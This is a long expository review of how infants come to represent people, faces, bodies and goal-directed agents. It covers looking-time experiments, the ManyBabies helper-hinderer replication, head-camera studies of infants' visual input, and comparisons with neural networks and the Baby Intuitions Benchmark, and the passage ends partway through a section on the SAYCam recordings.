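Between six and nine months, infants get worse at telling some faces apart, a change called perceptual narrowing. Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson reported in 2002 that six-month-olds could distinguish both individual monkeys and individual people, whereas nine-month-olds and adults could distinguish only people. In a later study, infants who regularly looked at pictures of monkeys between six and nine months could still tell monkeys apart. Sugita's macaques similarly specialised in the faces of whichever species they saw first.

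Simion and Di Giorgio explain narrowing with a "face space", in which each face is a point and the average of the faces an infant has seen is at the centre. With experience, the space adapts to the ways familiar faces differ. Human faces then spread out, while monkey faces crowd together because they differ from one another in other ways.

Infants' responses to voices also become more specific with age. Newborns listen equally to speech and monkey calls, but three-month-olds prefer speech. The newborns' lack of preference is surprising because they heard muffled speech in the womb, and *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that they prefer their mother's language to others. The shift toward speech differs from the monkey-face result because infants who come to prefer speech may still be able to tell monkey calls apart.

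Narrowing is only indirect evidence about the category of humans. A nine-month-old who cannot tell two monkeys apart may still see that both are monkeys, much as an adult can recognise sheep without being able to tell them apart. The experiments show that experience determines which faces infants learn to tell apart, and that this is not limited to human faces, since infants who see enough pictures of monkeys can still tell monkeys apart.

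Experience also leads infants to divide people into groups. Infants show early preferences for faces of their caregiver's sex and their own ethnic group, and those as young as three and a half months also prefer adult faces to infant ones, according to *Infant Sensitivity to Age-Based Social Categories in Full-Body Displays*. In one experiment, white three-month-olds preferred female faces to male ones when the faces were white but not when they were Asian. Pickron and Cheries describe nine-month-olds who formed a specific category for faces of their own race and a single general category for faces of all unfamiliar races. *The effect of familiarity on infants' social categorization capacity* (2021) found that white 11-month-olds also categorised Black adults differently from white adults, and that the infants' prior preferences did not explain the difference.

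Despite these divisions, infants still seem to include unfamiliar people in the category. Pickron and Cheries tested this with photographs of real faces, hidden in a box that infants could reach into but not see into. An experimenter took out a human face and put it back, then did the same with a face whose features had been replaced by shapes such as a triangle and a star. She secretly removed one of the two and let the infant find the other. An infant who believed that something remained in the box should keep searching.

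The 38 twelve-month-olds searched for 3.8 seconds on average when an object was missing and 2.2 seconds when the box should have been empty. Half of them saw white faces and half saw Black faces, and they did equally well with both, although 35 of the 38 were white. But when the two objects were a man's face and a woman's face, they searched for 2.1 seconds whether or not an object was missing. They did not treat a man and a woman as two individuals, though infants can distinguish male and female faces by three months. By 24 months, children searched longer for a missing second face.

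This is good evidence that 12-month-olds treat unfamiliar people as people, but weaker evidence that they have a special category of humans. Infants that age can also tell that a duck and a ball are two objects, so their success with a face and a non-face is unsurprising. Both objects had the outline and skin tone of a face, so infants had to rely on the eyes, nose and mouth to tell them apart. The 24-month-olds did worse than the younger group with the human and non-human faces, and the key comparison was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.090). They also showed no reliable difference on that comparison with Black faces, but only 17 children saw those.

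### Arms in the wrong place

Infants learn the layout of a body months after they become skilled at looking at faces. Slaughter, Heron and Sim (2002) showed 12-, 15- and 18-month-olds pictures of normal bodies beside scrambled ones, such as a body with arms growing out of its head. Only the 18-month-olds reliably noticed the difference. In a later study with line drawings, 15-month-olds noticed it too, but 12-month-olds did not.

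Other evidence suggests that infants know something about bodies earlier. They seem sensitive to the overall structure of a walking body in point-light displays by about seven months. Heron-Delaney and colleagues found that infants of three and a half months preferred humans to other primates even when the pictures showed only bodies. This preference need not conflict with the scrambled-body results, because a gorilla differs from a person in fur, colour and build, and an infant could prefer the person without knowing where the arms belong.

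Infants' expectations about bodies also depend on how closely the pictures resemble the bodies they see every day, according to *Infants' representations of the infant body in the first year of life* (Rigato, Filippetti and de Klerk, 2023). All the earlier studies had used adult bodies, so Rigato and colleagues tested infants between 5 and 14 months old with pictures of infant bodies, some with distorted proportions. Line drawings of adults may be a poor test of what babies know about bodies, and the failures at 12 months may partly reflect the drawings.

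Babies see fewer whole bodies than faces at close range, and the bodies they do see are usually clothed and often partly out of view. So if infants learn the human form from experience, we would expect them to grasp body shape late. A late grasp is harder to reconcile with an inborn picture of a whole person, unless that picture is very sketchy or matures late.

### One concept or several

An infant with a single concept of a person would expect something with a human face to have a human body and to behave like a person. Newborns do not seem to connect these features. Heron-Delaney and colleagues found that newborns preferred human faces to those of other primates, but showed no preference when the pictures included both head and body. At three and a half months, infants preferred humans whether they saw the head, the body or both. The researchers attribute this change to experience with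 people rather than an innate ability to detect whole humans. However, as described earlier, Di Giorgio's team found that newborns show no preference for human faces when the pictures match in contrast and detail.

Infants develop links between appearance and behaviour during their first year. *Early Attention to Animacy* (2021) describes experiments in which seven-month-olds were surprised when an object moved by itself but not when a person did. These infants had connected how people look with what people can do, but they could have done so without connecting people's appearance to their voices. None of the experiments on counting or body shape tested whether a face leads an infant to expect speech.

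Dolls are a useful test of whether infants apply one concept throughout. In the counting experiments, ten-month-olds distinguished humanlike dolls from dogs and other objects but not from one another, as if the dolls were people. These infants grouped dolls by their human appearance, but *Early Attention to Animacy* reports that nine-week-olds smile and vocalise more at a person than at a doll, even when researchers control for familiarity.

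The difference in age and method may explain some of this, and a person who moves and responds is easier to smile at than a doll. But if infants had one concept of a human that governed everything they did, they should classify a doll the same way in both cases. It seems more likely that infants start with overlapping categories for things with faces, things that move themselves and partners who respond, and that these coincide in practice because the things that fit all three are nearly always people.

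## How infants, and machines given the same tests, understand agents and goals

An infant who recognises a face or a moving body can tell that someone is there, but not what that person will do next. A woman who walks to the fridge probably wants food, and an observer who understands this can predict that she will open the door. Observers can also treat animals and machines as agents with goals. Experiments on agents test an ability infants need for living with people, and how far they extend it beyond people.

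### A hand that always takes the same toy

Most of this research builds on an experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Infants of six and nine months watched a small stage with two toys on it, such as a bear on the left and a ball on the right. A hand reached in and grasped the bear on every trial until the infants lost interest. The experimenter then swapped the toys' positions out of the infants' sight. On some test trials, the hand moved to the right, along a path the infants had not seen before, and grasped the bear. On others, it moved to the left as before and grasped the ball.

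Infants looked longer when the hand took the ball. If they had remembered only the movement, they should have looked longer at the reach to the right, since they were already bored with the reach to the left. They seem to have remembered that the person went for the bear. They did not look longer at the new toy when a rod touched the toys instead of a hand, or when a person touched a toy in an unfamiliar way, with the back of the hand.

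Woodward argues in a later review that infants respond differently to novel events depending on whether there are cues that the moving thing is alive or has a goal. On this argument, the findings are not easily explained by repeated contact between hand and toy, or by the hand drawing attention to whatever it grasps, which could lead infants to notice a different toy without thinking about goals. After watching an adult reach for one of two toys, seven-month-olds also tend to choose that toy themselves.

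The first phase of the experiment is ambiguous, though. The person might want the bear, or might want to reach the left side of the stage whatever is there. If R stands for the reaches an infant has seen so far, Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs, gives the odds between the two explanations:

P(toy | R) / P(place | R) = [P(R | toy) / P(R | place)] × [P(toy) / P(place)]

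Before the swap the bear is always on the left, so both explanations predict every reach equally well and the first fraction on the right-hand side equals 1. An ideal observer ends with the odds it started with, however many reaches it watches. So if infants reason at all like this, those who look longer at the new toy already assumed before the experiment that people reach for things rather than places.

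Infants do not make this assumption from the start. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up without help, look equally long at both test events. The two main theories differ over what changes in the following months.

### Learning from one's own hands

One theory is that infants come to understand other people's goals by pursuing their own. Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham tested this in 2005 by giving three-month-olds "sticky mittens", which had Velcro on the palms so that a clumsy swipe could pick up a toy. Some infants played with the mittens for a few minutes before watching a version of Woodward's test, and others watched the test first. Only those who had played first looked longer when the actor took a new toy.

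Both groups were the same age and had been watching adult hands all their lives, so a few minutes of successful reaching seems to have made the difference. The mittens also gave infants a close view of toys moving with a hand, but Gerson and Woodward (2014) later found that infants who only watched such events did not get the same benefit as infants who acted.

More complicated actions follow a similar pattern. Young infants often fail to pull a blanket to get an out-of-reach toy lying on it, even when they are physically able to. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo and Spelke, 2023) describes a parallel change in how infants interpret others. When an actor opens a box with a toy inside, older infants infer that she wants the toy. Younger ones do not, although infants of 5 to 10 months can already infer the goal of a direct reach.

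Where infants look during an action also depends on experience. From about seven months they look ahead to the object a hand is about to grasp, according to *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions*, but they take a few more months to do the same for a mechanical claw. They anticipate best when they can perform the action themselves and have often seen the actor. These parallels are weaker evidence than the mittens experiments, because an infant's own skills and its understanding of others might both improve as its brain matures.

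### Circles that take the shortest route

The other theory is that infants have abstract expectations about agents that don't come from their own actions. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues presented the best-known evidence in 1995. They showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a block between them. Once the infants had lost interest, the block disappeared. The small circle then either made the same jump or went straight to the large one.

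Infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. With no block in the way, it had become a pointless detour. In a control group, the block had never been in the circle's path, so the jump had always been pointless, and infants did not look longer at it in the test. Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient route the situation allows. They called this way of interpreting events the "teleological stance". It requires only a goal, an action and any obstacles, with no assumption that the agent has thoughts or feelings.

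It is hard to see how these infants could have learned about circles from moving their own bodies. But by 12 months they had been reaching for things for more than half their lives, and they may have generalised from that. In a later study by Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, nine-month-olds passed a similar test and six-month-olds did not, which fits either theory.

Two studies therefore tested infants who could not yet reach. Amy Skerry, Susan Carey and Spelke (2013) combined the efficiency test with the mittens. Three-month-olds first practised picking up toys with no barrier in the way, then watched an actor reach over a barrier for an object. Once the barrier was gone, infants who had picked up toys looked longer when the actor still reached in a high arc than when the actor reached directly. Infants who had not managed to pick up toys looked equally long at both reaches.

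The training included no obstacles, so it could hardly have taught infants to go around them. Skerry and colleagues suggested that practice helps infants recognise what an actor is trying to get, and that infants then apply a general expectation of efficiency they already have. On this view, the sticky mittens did not give infants the idea of a goal. Those who think infants learn to expect efficiency can reply that infants without effective practice showed no such expectation, so the experiment does not show that infants had one before training.

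Shari Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to answer that objection by leaving out the mittens. In five experiments with 152 three-month-olds, an actor reached for an object either efficiently or by an unnecessary detour. When she simply picked the object up, infants showed no strong preference for either event. But when the object changed as soon as she touched it, they looked longer at the inefficient reach. This difference disappeared if a short gap in space and time separated the touch from the change, as expected if infants saw her as causing the change. Perhaps a visible effect shows infants what the reach was for.

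In Woodward's original test, it is unclear to three-month-olds whether the person is reaching for a particular toy or a particular place. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, tried to remove this ambiguity. Some infants saw the person reach for the same toy wherever it was, while others saw her reach to the same place whichever toy was there. Three-month-olds learned whether her goal was the toy or the place, but they did not infer goals from passive movements.

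In Bayes' rule, this evidence makes the first fraction differ from 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who wants the bear reaches for it 90% of the time, and one who wants the left side of the stage reaches there 90% of the time. Each time she takes the bear from the right side, the odds that she wants the bear rather than the left side increase ninefold. Two such reaches turn even odds into 81 to 1. Three-month-olds may therefore be able to infer goals but lack the assumption that people usually reach for objects. Practice with mittens might supply that assumption.

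This is the most convincing reconciliation of the two theories. It explains why experience matters so much in Woodward's test and why infants without it can still succeed when the evidence is clearer. The experiments with three-month-olds also count against the strong claim that infants must pursue goals themselves before they can recognise them in others. But the reconciliation does not establish an innate prior. A three-month-old has watched people pick up bottles, open curtains and switch on lamps for hundreds of hours, and could have learned from this that people act efficiently. To rule out learning by observation, researchers would need to test much younger infants or raise animals without letting them see others act, as in the studies of faces.

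Looking times also may not capture everything an infant expects. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* compared them with eye movements made during an action. Nine-month-olds' looking times after the action depended on which toy the actor took, as in Woodward's experiment, but their anticipatory glances did not. If anything, they glanced towards the place where the actor had reached before.

### Boxes and claws as agents

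Infants treated one of the circles as having a goal even though it had no face, limbs or eyes, and they can do the same with a box. Yuyan Luo and Baillargeon (2005) showed five-month-olds a box that moved by itself and repeatedly approached one of two objects. After the objects changed places, the infants looked longer when the box approached the object it had not approached before. Infants of this age had not treated the rod in Woodward's experiment as an agent, though it looked no less like a person than a box does.

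When only one object was present in the first phase, infants did not look longer if the box later went to a new object. Luo and Baillargeon thought that infants need to see an agent choose before they can tell what it prefers. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* concludes instead that infants can form expectations about an agent's goal without seeing a choice. In that experiment, infants saw an agent go around an obstacle to reach a single object, and a second object appeared only in the test. In a control condition, the agent took the same path with no obstacle in the way. Seeing an agent take an efficient path around an obstacle may be enough evidence of its goal.

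A movement's outcome can also affect whether infants see an agent behind it. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* tested six-month-olds with mechanical claws, which infants do not normally treat as having goals. One claw opened a box that a puppet was trying to open, and another closed it. Infants then saw a version of Woodward's test with the claw in place of the hand. They attributed a goal to the claw that had closed the box but not to the one that had opened it. The evidence for the difference between the groups was modest (p < 0.05) and the result needs replication, but if it is right, infants can come to see a machine as an agent because it did something bad.

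These findings support Surian and Caldi's suggestion that infants separate agents from inert objects, but they also cast doubt on the claim that the category has the right scope. "Agent" is broader than "human" because it includes boxes, circles and some claws. It is also narrower in some situations, since infants in Woodward's work did not treat every human movement as directed at a goal, and a sleeping person pursues no visible goal. Adults can still recognize the sleeper as a person because they know that the same person was making tea an hour ago. A learner that defined people by what they do would have to add that knowledge.

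### Helpers and hinderers

Seeing that something has a goal is different from caring what happens to it. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants prefer characters that help others. In their "hill" show, a wooden shape with eyes tried and failed to climb a slope. One character pushed it up from behind, and another pushed it down from above. When an experimenter held out the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

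If infants do this reliably, they evaluate agents by how those agents treat third parties. The result attracted great interest because that is close to the beginnings of a moral sense. In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced up and down, as if pleased, when it reached the top, and infants might merely have liked the character that went with the bouncing.

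Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other. She varied whether the climber bounced and whether it showed its goal by looking towards the top of the hill. She reported that infants' preference for the helper depended on the climber's gaze. That supports the social explanation, since infants need to know where the climber wants to go to tell who is helping it.

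Other laboratories had trouble obtaining the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice tried to replicate a later study in which 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper after a puppet show about a protagonist struggling to open a box. The first attempt followed the original methods as closely as possible and the second changed them slightly, but neither reproduced the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers*, showed animated videos of the hill scene to infants of 14 to 16 months, after getting detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of 32 infants reached for the helper, as expected by chance.

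The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium in which many laboratories run the same infant study. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported in 2025 that 37 laboratories had shown the hill show to 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and that 567 of them provided usable data. Of the infants who saw a climber with a goal, 49.34% chose the helper. Others saw characters push an inanimate object up or down, and 55.85% of them chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

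If about half of the 567 infants saw the climber with a goal, the margin of error on the share of them who chose the helper is about six percentage points. A true preference much above 55% would then be unlikely under the replication's conditions. In the 2007 study, 26 of the 28 infants, or 93%, chose the helper. That result may have been due to chance, or to some feature of the original experiment that the replication lacked.

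The infants' choices could have depended on how thoroughly they had taken in the events. The published replication reported that infants who had watched until they lost interest were more likely to choose the helper, or the character that pushed the object up, than infants who had not (53.29% against 49.21%). In a correction to *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), Lucca and colleagues explained that their analysis had measured this difference only in the condition with the inanimate object. Across both conditions there was no reliable effect, though the evidence for no effect was only slight.

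Hamlin took part in the replication. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, she, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) write that it is difficult to tell whether the prediction failed because the preference does not exist or because this method does not bring it out. They also mention possible effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. All 37 laboratories used the same method, so the study's size makes the result precise for that method but does not show what would happen with another.

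Hamlin's later experiments use a different show, in which a bear drops its ball. One rabbit always returns the ball and another always runs off with it. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) chose this show for *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* because a 2018 meta-analysis had suggested that it produces a stronger effect than the box show. Infants watched at home by video call, and the experimenter could not see which rabbit was which. After eight events, the two rabbits appeared side by side for 30 seconds and a recorded voice asked the infant which one it liked.

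Twenty-two of the 24 infants looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6. The researchers published their plan before collecting data, so they could not have chosen a convenient analysis of looking times afterwards. The result is strong for such a small study, but it does not directly contradict the ManyBabies result, because the scene, the infants' ages and the measure all differed. Infants might look at a character for reasons other than liking it. Woo and colleagues also point to meta-analyses that still found a preference after including failed replications, but one of these, the 2018 analysis, was published years before the ManyBabies study and so could not include it.

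Two further experiments in the same paper suggest that the preference is fragile even if it is real. In the first, one rabbit acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other rabbit was consistent throughout. Infants looked somewhat longer at the rabbit that had been more helpful overall, but this difference disappeared in other analyses of the same data, and only 27 of 48 infants showed it. They also did not look reliably longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed. In the second experiment, the odd act came first, and 35 of 69 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, again what chance would produce.

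Parents sometimes hand their baby a toy and sometimes take one away. If a single lapse can disrupt an 11-month-old's evaluation of a puppet, then infants' attachment to their parents probably does not depend on adding up kind and unkind acts. The helper studies are therefore poor evidence that infants care about humans as a category. Even in the successful ones, infants choose between two puppets, which are agents but not human.

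### The same tests for machines

Because these experiments need no language, researchers can give a version of them to a computer program. Gandhi and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, built five sets of tests from the infant studies. Simple shapes move around a small world seen from above, with objects they may approach and barriers that may block them. As *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes, the program watches eight trials in which an agent behaves consistently, then one more that ends either plausibly or implausibly.

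| Test | What the program should expect | An implausible ending |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Agents take efficient routes, unless they have shown otherwise | A detour after the barrier has gone |
| Preference | An agent seeks the kind of object it sought before | The agent goes for the other object |
| Several agents | Different agents may want different objects | A familiar agent abandons its own preference |
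| Inaccessible goals | An agent that cannot reach one goal may go for another | It ignores its usual goal although nothing blocks it |
| Instrumental actions | Agents do things that help them reach a goal | It fetches a key when nothing is locked |

Researchers measure how long infants look at a surprising event, but for a program they measure the size of its prediction errors, such as errors in predicting where an agent will go. The program passes an item if its error is larger for the implausible ending than for the plausible one, and a program that guesses passes half the time.

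The neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested did not reason like infants. Gala Stojnić and colleagues then gave the tests to both 11-month-old infants and networks, and published the comparison in 2023. Infants expected agents to go after objects rather than places and, by default, to act efficiently. The networks did not capture these expectations. According to the summary in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), AI models often took an agent to be heading for a location.

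Woodward's experiment left open the same choice between toy and place. When a network sees an agent repeatedly go to one spot and pick up one object, the data don't favor either explanation, so its answer depends on what its design and earlier training make easy to learn. A position on a screen is easy for a network to track. The nine-month-olds who looked in anticipation at the old location made much the same choice, so the difference between infants and these networks may depend partly on which measure researchers use.

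A program can pass the tests if its designers supply the right assumptions. The Bayesian model from 2022 starts from the idea that agents have goals, differ in what they prefer and differ in how efficiently they act. Models of this kind usually assume that an agent is more likely to choose an action the less it costs on the way to its goal, for example

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

where β is high for an agent that wastes little effort and near zero for one that wanders about. The model works backwards from the eight trials to the likely goal and the likely β, and then judges whether the last trial fits. It achieved near-perfect accuracy on most of the tests and did better than the networks.

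This success shows that a few abstract assumptions about agents are enough for the task, but not that infants' brains contain them. It is also only weak evidence on whether the assumptions are necessary, because the 2021 networks were small and had trained on a narrow set of simple scenes. The comparison does count against the idea that any learner watching agents move will form the concept of a goal that infants have, since these networks learned other regularities that predicted the training scenes.

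### Recent models and what their tests ask

*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants* tested whether a network benefits from learning concepts in the order that infants do. Infants build later concepts on earlier ones, whereas most networks learn a task in one go. The paper focused on animacy and goals, and found that networks that had learned these concepts first were better at predicting what would happen next in a scene and needed less data. The concept of a goal was thus useful for prediction, as the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. But the researchers chose to teach it, so the experiment does not show that a network would learn it without help.

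Other recent benchmarks borrow from developmental psychology but test different abilities. *BabyVision* (2026) contains 388 questions of 22 types about basic visual skills, such as following a moving object or telling apart slightly different shapes. Models that handle both images and text did substantially worse than people, although many of them do well on tasks that demand expert knowledge. Laboratories have released more capable models since these results appeared in January 2026. Weak vision could make a model fail a test like the Baby Intuitions Benchmark whether or not it understood goals, because it might not see which object the agent had approached.

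*BabyReasoningBench* (2026) gives written versions of classic developmental tasks to "baby language models", which train on the kind of language young children hear. Some are false-belief tasks, in which a character typically leaves a toy in one place, someone moves it while the character is away, and the question is where the character will look for it. Children usually begin to answer correctly between the ages of three and five, though 15-month-olds seem to expect the character to search where they left the toy when an experiment measures only the infants' gaze. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models that process images and text with children on a range of cognitive tasks.

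A written test leaves out the most important step here, identifying the agent. In Woodward's experiment nobody tells the infant that the hand belongs to someone who wants something, and in the animations nobody says that the circle is an agent. The infant has to pick the agent out of moving shapes. In a written story about a named girl who puts her toy in the basket, the reader already knows who the agent is.

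Large models trained on ordinary text also learn from writing that often mentions goals and wishes, and their training data may include descriptions of these experiments. If a model passes a written version, that shows the concept of an agent can be learned from human writing, as expected. To test whether a learner would form the concept by itself, researchers would need to train a model only on scenes without language, with no built-in mechanism for representing goals, and then test it with the toys' positions changed.

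## What infants see, and what neural networks learn from similar input

The networks that did badly on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark had trained on simple shapes in a small animated world. Babies learn from much richer input, which developmental psychologists have recorded with small cameras worn on babies' heads. Computer scientists have since trained networks on some of these recordings to find out what a learner with no built-in interest in people can learn from a baby's view.

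### Faces at close range

Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, gave 22 families in Indiana a hat with a 22-gram camera. Parents recorded a few hours of ordinary waking life with babies between 1 and 11 months old. The researchers took one frame from every five seconds of video, 72,150 in all, and counted a face as present if at least three of four coders saw all or part of one.

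The youngest babies had a face in view for nearly 15 minutes of every hour, and the oldest for about 5. Jayaraman and colleagues used these rates and published sleep figures to estimate that a three-month-old has been awake for about 800 hours, with faces in view for about 210 of them. By 11 months, the totals are about 3,100 hours awake and 620 with faces in view.

Each baby's recordings included about eight different people on average, but a few of them accounted for most of the faces. The faces were also close, and for the youngest babies most were within two feet, roughly the farthest a newborn can make out an adult's iris. At every age, more than half of the faces showed both eyes.

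A crude bias works well on input like this. Suppose again that it responds to 90% of faces and 5% of other things, and that each frame contains one thing the baby could respond to. If faces appear in a quarter of frames, about 86% of the bias's responses would be to faces. If they appear in a twelfth of frames, as for the oldest babies, about 62% would be. So a bias that fades after the first months, as CONSPEC supposedly does, would have been active when it was most accurate.

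The early months may also matter for later skill at perceiving faces. Jayaraman and colleagues cite studies of people whose cataracts kept them from seeing normally in early infancy. Even after surgery, they grew up with lasting difficulty in processing the arrangement of a face's features. This suggests that the brain needs to see faces early, but these children may also have seen fewer faces up close, because adults may not lean over an older baby with newly restored sight as they do over a newborn.

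Most head-camera studies have recorded infants from similar American families. *Comparing early face experiences across two communities* used 112,000 images from 44 infants in a mid-size US town and a crowded fishing village in India. The American babies saw more faces overall, while the Indian babies saw a larger number of different people. In both places, most of the faces each baby saw belonged to the same few people, and faces became rarer and more distant over the first year.

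### From faces to hands

Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2017), in *Why are Faces Denser in the Visual Experiences of Younger Than Older Infants?*, tested whether faces become rarer because adults leave older babies alone more. Parents of 84 children between 3 and 24 months old noted every half hour how many people were in the same room as the child. In every age group, at least one person was there about 95% of the time or more. The researchers also coded 108,984 head-camera frames from 36 infants for whether a face was in view and whether any part of another person was.

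Some part of another person appeared in 39.6% of frames, and this share did not change with age. Faces appeared in 23.2% of frames from the seven youngest infants and 8.8% of frames from the seven oldest. When a person was in view, a face was visible 65% of the time for babies two months or younger and 25% of the time for children over 18 months.

As infants get older, they see fewer faces and more hands. Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016), in *From faces to hands*, analysed 143 hours of video from 34 infants and found that faces were frequent early on and hands were frequent later, mostly touching objects. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that the hand is handling something in over 85% of hand images.

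Three times out of four, a toddler with another person in view sees parts of the body, such as a forearm, a knee or a pair of hands, without a face. The child therefore has to connect these pieces to form one category of person, which is more complicated than simply seeing people and grouping them. Fausey and colleagues found that hands and faces appeared together in the recordings more often than chance would produce, so the recordings do contain evidence of the connection.

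Newer recordings show a more complicated pattern than a simple decline. For *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years*, Nikolov and D'Souza (2026) recorded 29 children aged 2 to 30 months playing at home. Software detected a face in 19.6% of 5.67 million frames. Their camera covered 116 degrees vertically, compared with 41 degrees in the Indiana studies, so it could capture adults standing over a child. Faces in the middle of the frame declined steeply over the first year and then became slightly more common. Faces in the top third increased early in the second year, around when children start to walk, and then declined again.

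An older camera would have missed those faces high in the view. But the sample had roughly one child for each month of age, so a few unusual families could change the age trend. The software also missed about a fifth of the faces in a check on toddlers' videos. The finding that faces are frequent early on is better supported, because the newer study shows it too.

### Who chooses the view

An infant's head camera records a biased sample of the world. A newborn can hardly turn its head, so adults decide what it sees, and they often put their faces in front of it. Jayaraman and colleagues, following the attachment theorist John Bowlby, think the baby helps to bring this about, because adults respond warmly when a baby looks at them. If so, a baby with no interest in faces would probably see fewer of them.

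Faces become rarer in babies' view as they get older. *What have we learned about infant visual attention* connects this change with babies' growing ability to sit up, turn and get about, which gives them more control over what they see. It does not seem to reflect a loss of interest in faces. In *Development of infants' attention to faces during the first year*, Frank, Vul and Johnson (2008) tracked the eyes of adults and of infants aged three, six and nine months as they watched clips from *A Charlie Brown Christmas*. Over the same months in which faces become rarer in babies' view, the tendency to look at faces in the film increased with age.

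The camera also records what is in front of a child, which isn't always what the child is looking at. According to *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science*, studies that track children's gaze as they play with a parent find that the children direct only 2% to 12% of their visual attention to faces. Most of those sessions last only minutes and involve toys, which compete with faces for attention.

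Infants and adults both shape what an infant sees, so the contents of that view cannot show that infants manage without priors. If a baby's bias towards faces encourages its mother to lean in, the bias has helped produce the statistics that a learning theorist would cite to show it is unnecessary. Jayaraman and colleagues treat the input and the bias as complementary, because a newborn's helplessness brings faces close and an inborn template makes the newborn attend to them. The same problem affects networks trained on a baby's video, since even if the network has no social priors, a child who has them, and the adults around that child, decided where the camera pointed.

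### What a network without social priors still has

A vision neural network turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers through many layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between layers. A network has no social priors if those strengths start out random and its designers built in nothing about faces, bodies, living movement or agents. Such a network still has other biases.

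Some of a neural network's biases come from its architecture. In a convolutional network such as AlexNet, each unit in the early layers responds to a small patch of the picture. The same filters run across the whole picture, so a pattern produces much the same response wherever it appears. Later layers combine patches into larger patterns, which makes it easy to represent arrangements of parts, such as two dark spots above a third.

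The training objective adds more. In contrastive learning, a common form of self-supervised learning, a program takes two random crops of one picture, alters their colours and feeds both to the network, which turns them into lists of numbers z₁ and z₂. Training reduces

loss = −log [ exp(sim(z₁, z₂)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z₁, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim measures how alike two lists are, the sum runs over z₂ and crops of other pictures, and τ controls how heavily the closest rivals count. The loss is small when two crops of the same picture resemble each other more than they resemble crops of other pictures. The network therefore keeps whatever such crops tend to share and discards much of the rest.

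This objective could help a network connect the parts of a person. If one crop shows a mother's face and the other shows her hand, training makes their representations more alike. But if the hand is holding a spoon, other pairs of crops will do the same for the hand and the spoon. In a toddler's view, hands are nearly always touching something and faces are usually out of sight, so the network might associate hands more closely with objects than with faces, though the objective alone doesn't determine this.

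People also choose the data. Photographers put people and pets in the middle of the frame, and labels name the things people care to distinguish. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a large network without labels on 10 million stills from YouTube videos. One of its units became selective for human faces, and the network was also sensitive to cat faces and human bodies. The experiment showed that such categories can emerge without labels. It is weaker evidence of what a learner would find in the world at large, because people who upload videos like to film faces and cats.

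### Faces in networks that never saw one

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Seungdae Baek, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues gave AlexNet random connections instead of training it. They showed it pictures of faces and other things, and looked for units that responded most to faces. Such units appeared reliably and behaved in several ways like face-selective neurons in monkeys. A simple classifier could detect faces from these units' responses alone.

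The probable reason is the large number of units. Each unit in a late layer sums a random mixture of simpler features, and among tens of thousands of units some will respond more strongly to a rounded outline with dark patches inside it. A few selective units would be weak evidence, since a layer of 40,000 units should produce about 40 false positives at a threshold of one in a thousand. The classifier's success is better evidence that the units carry usable information.

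Baek and colleagues also found units selective for objects other than faces, so the random network had no special bias towards people. Unlike a newborn, which turns towards face-like patterns, the untrained network has nothing that makes it prefer one input to another. If random wiring already provides cells that respond to faces, evolution might have needed only to connect some of them to eye movements to produce the newborn's preference. That would be a much smaller innate prior than a stored picture of a face.

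The face-deprived network of Xu, Zhang and colleagues could distinguish faces despite never having trained on any. Some of its channels (groups of units that share a filter) had become selective for faces, though less so than in a network trained on the full set of pictures. Xu and colleagues concluded that a specialised face module can develop from experience with other things, and that experience with faces then sharpens it.

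The macaques whose carers wore masks seem to contradict this, since they did not develop normal face-selective regions. But a brain scan detects patches where many selective cells sit together, whereas the researchers could examine the network one channel at a time. The monkeys may have had scattered face-selective cells, too few to show up in a scan. The network had also learned to sort photographs into hundreds of labelled kinds, a harder visual task than telling one toy from another.

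Both experiments used AlexNet, a 2012 design that is tiny by current standards, but they are still good evidence that a learner can represent faces fairly well without inborn knowledge of faces or experience with them. "Face" is therefore easily learnable. The experiments are not evidence that faces would be prominent in a learner's representations, because in both cases the researchers searched for the face units.

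### Learning from one child's video

Networks trained on video from a baby's own viewpoint come closer to the infant's situation. The main source of this video has been SAYCam, recordings from three children who wore head cameras for one or two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) gives the total as about 500 hours, of which 221 came from one child, known as S. Researchers can test what a network has learned using frames from S's videos that are labeled in 26 classes.

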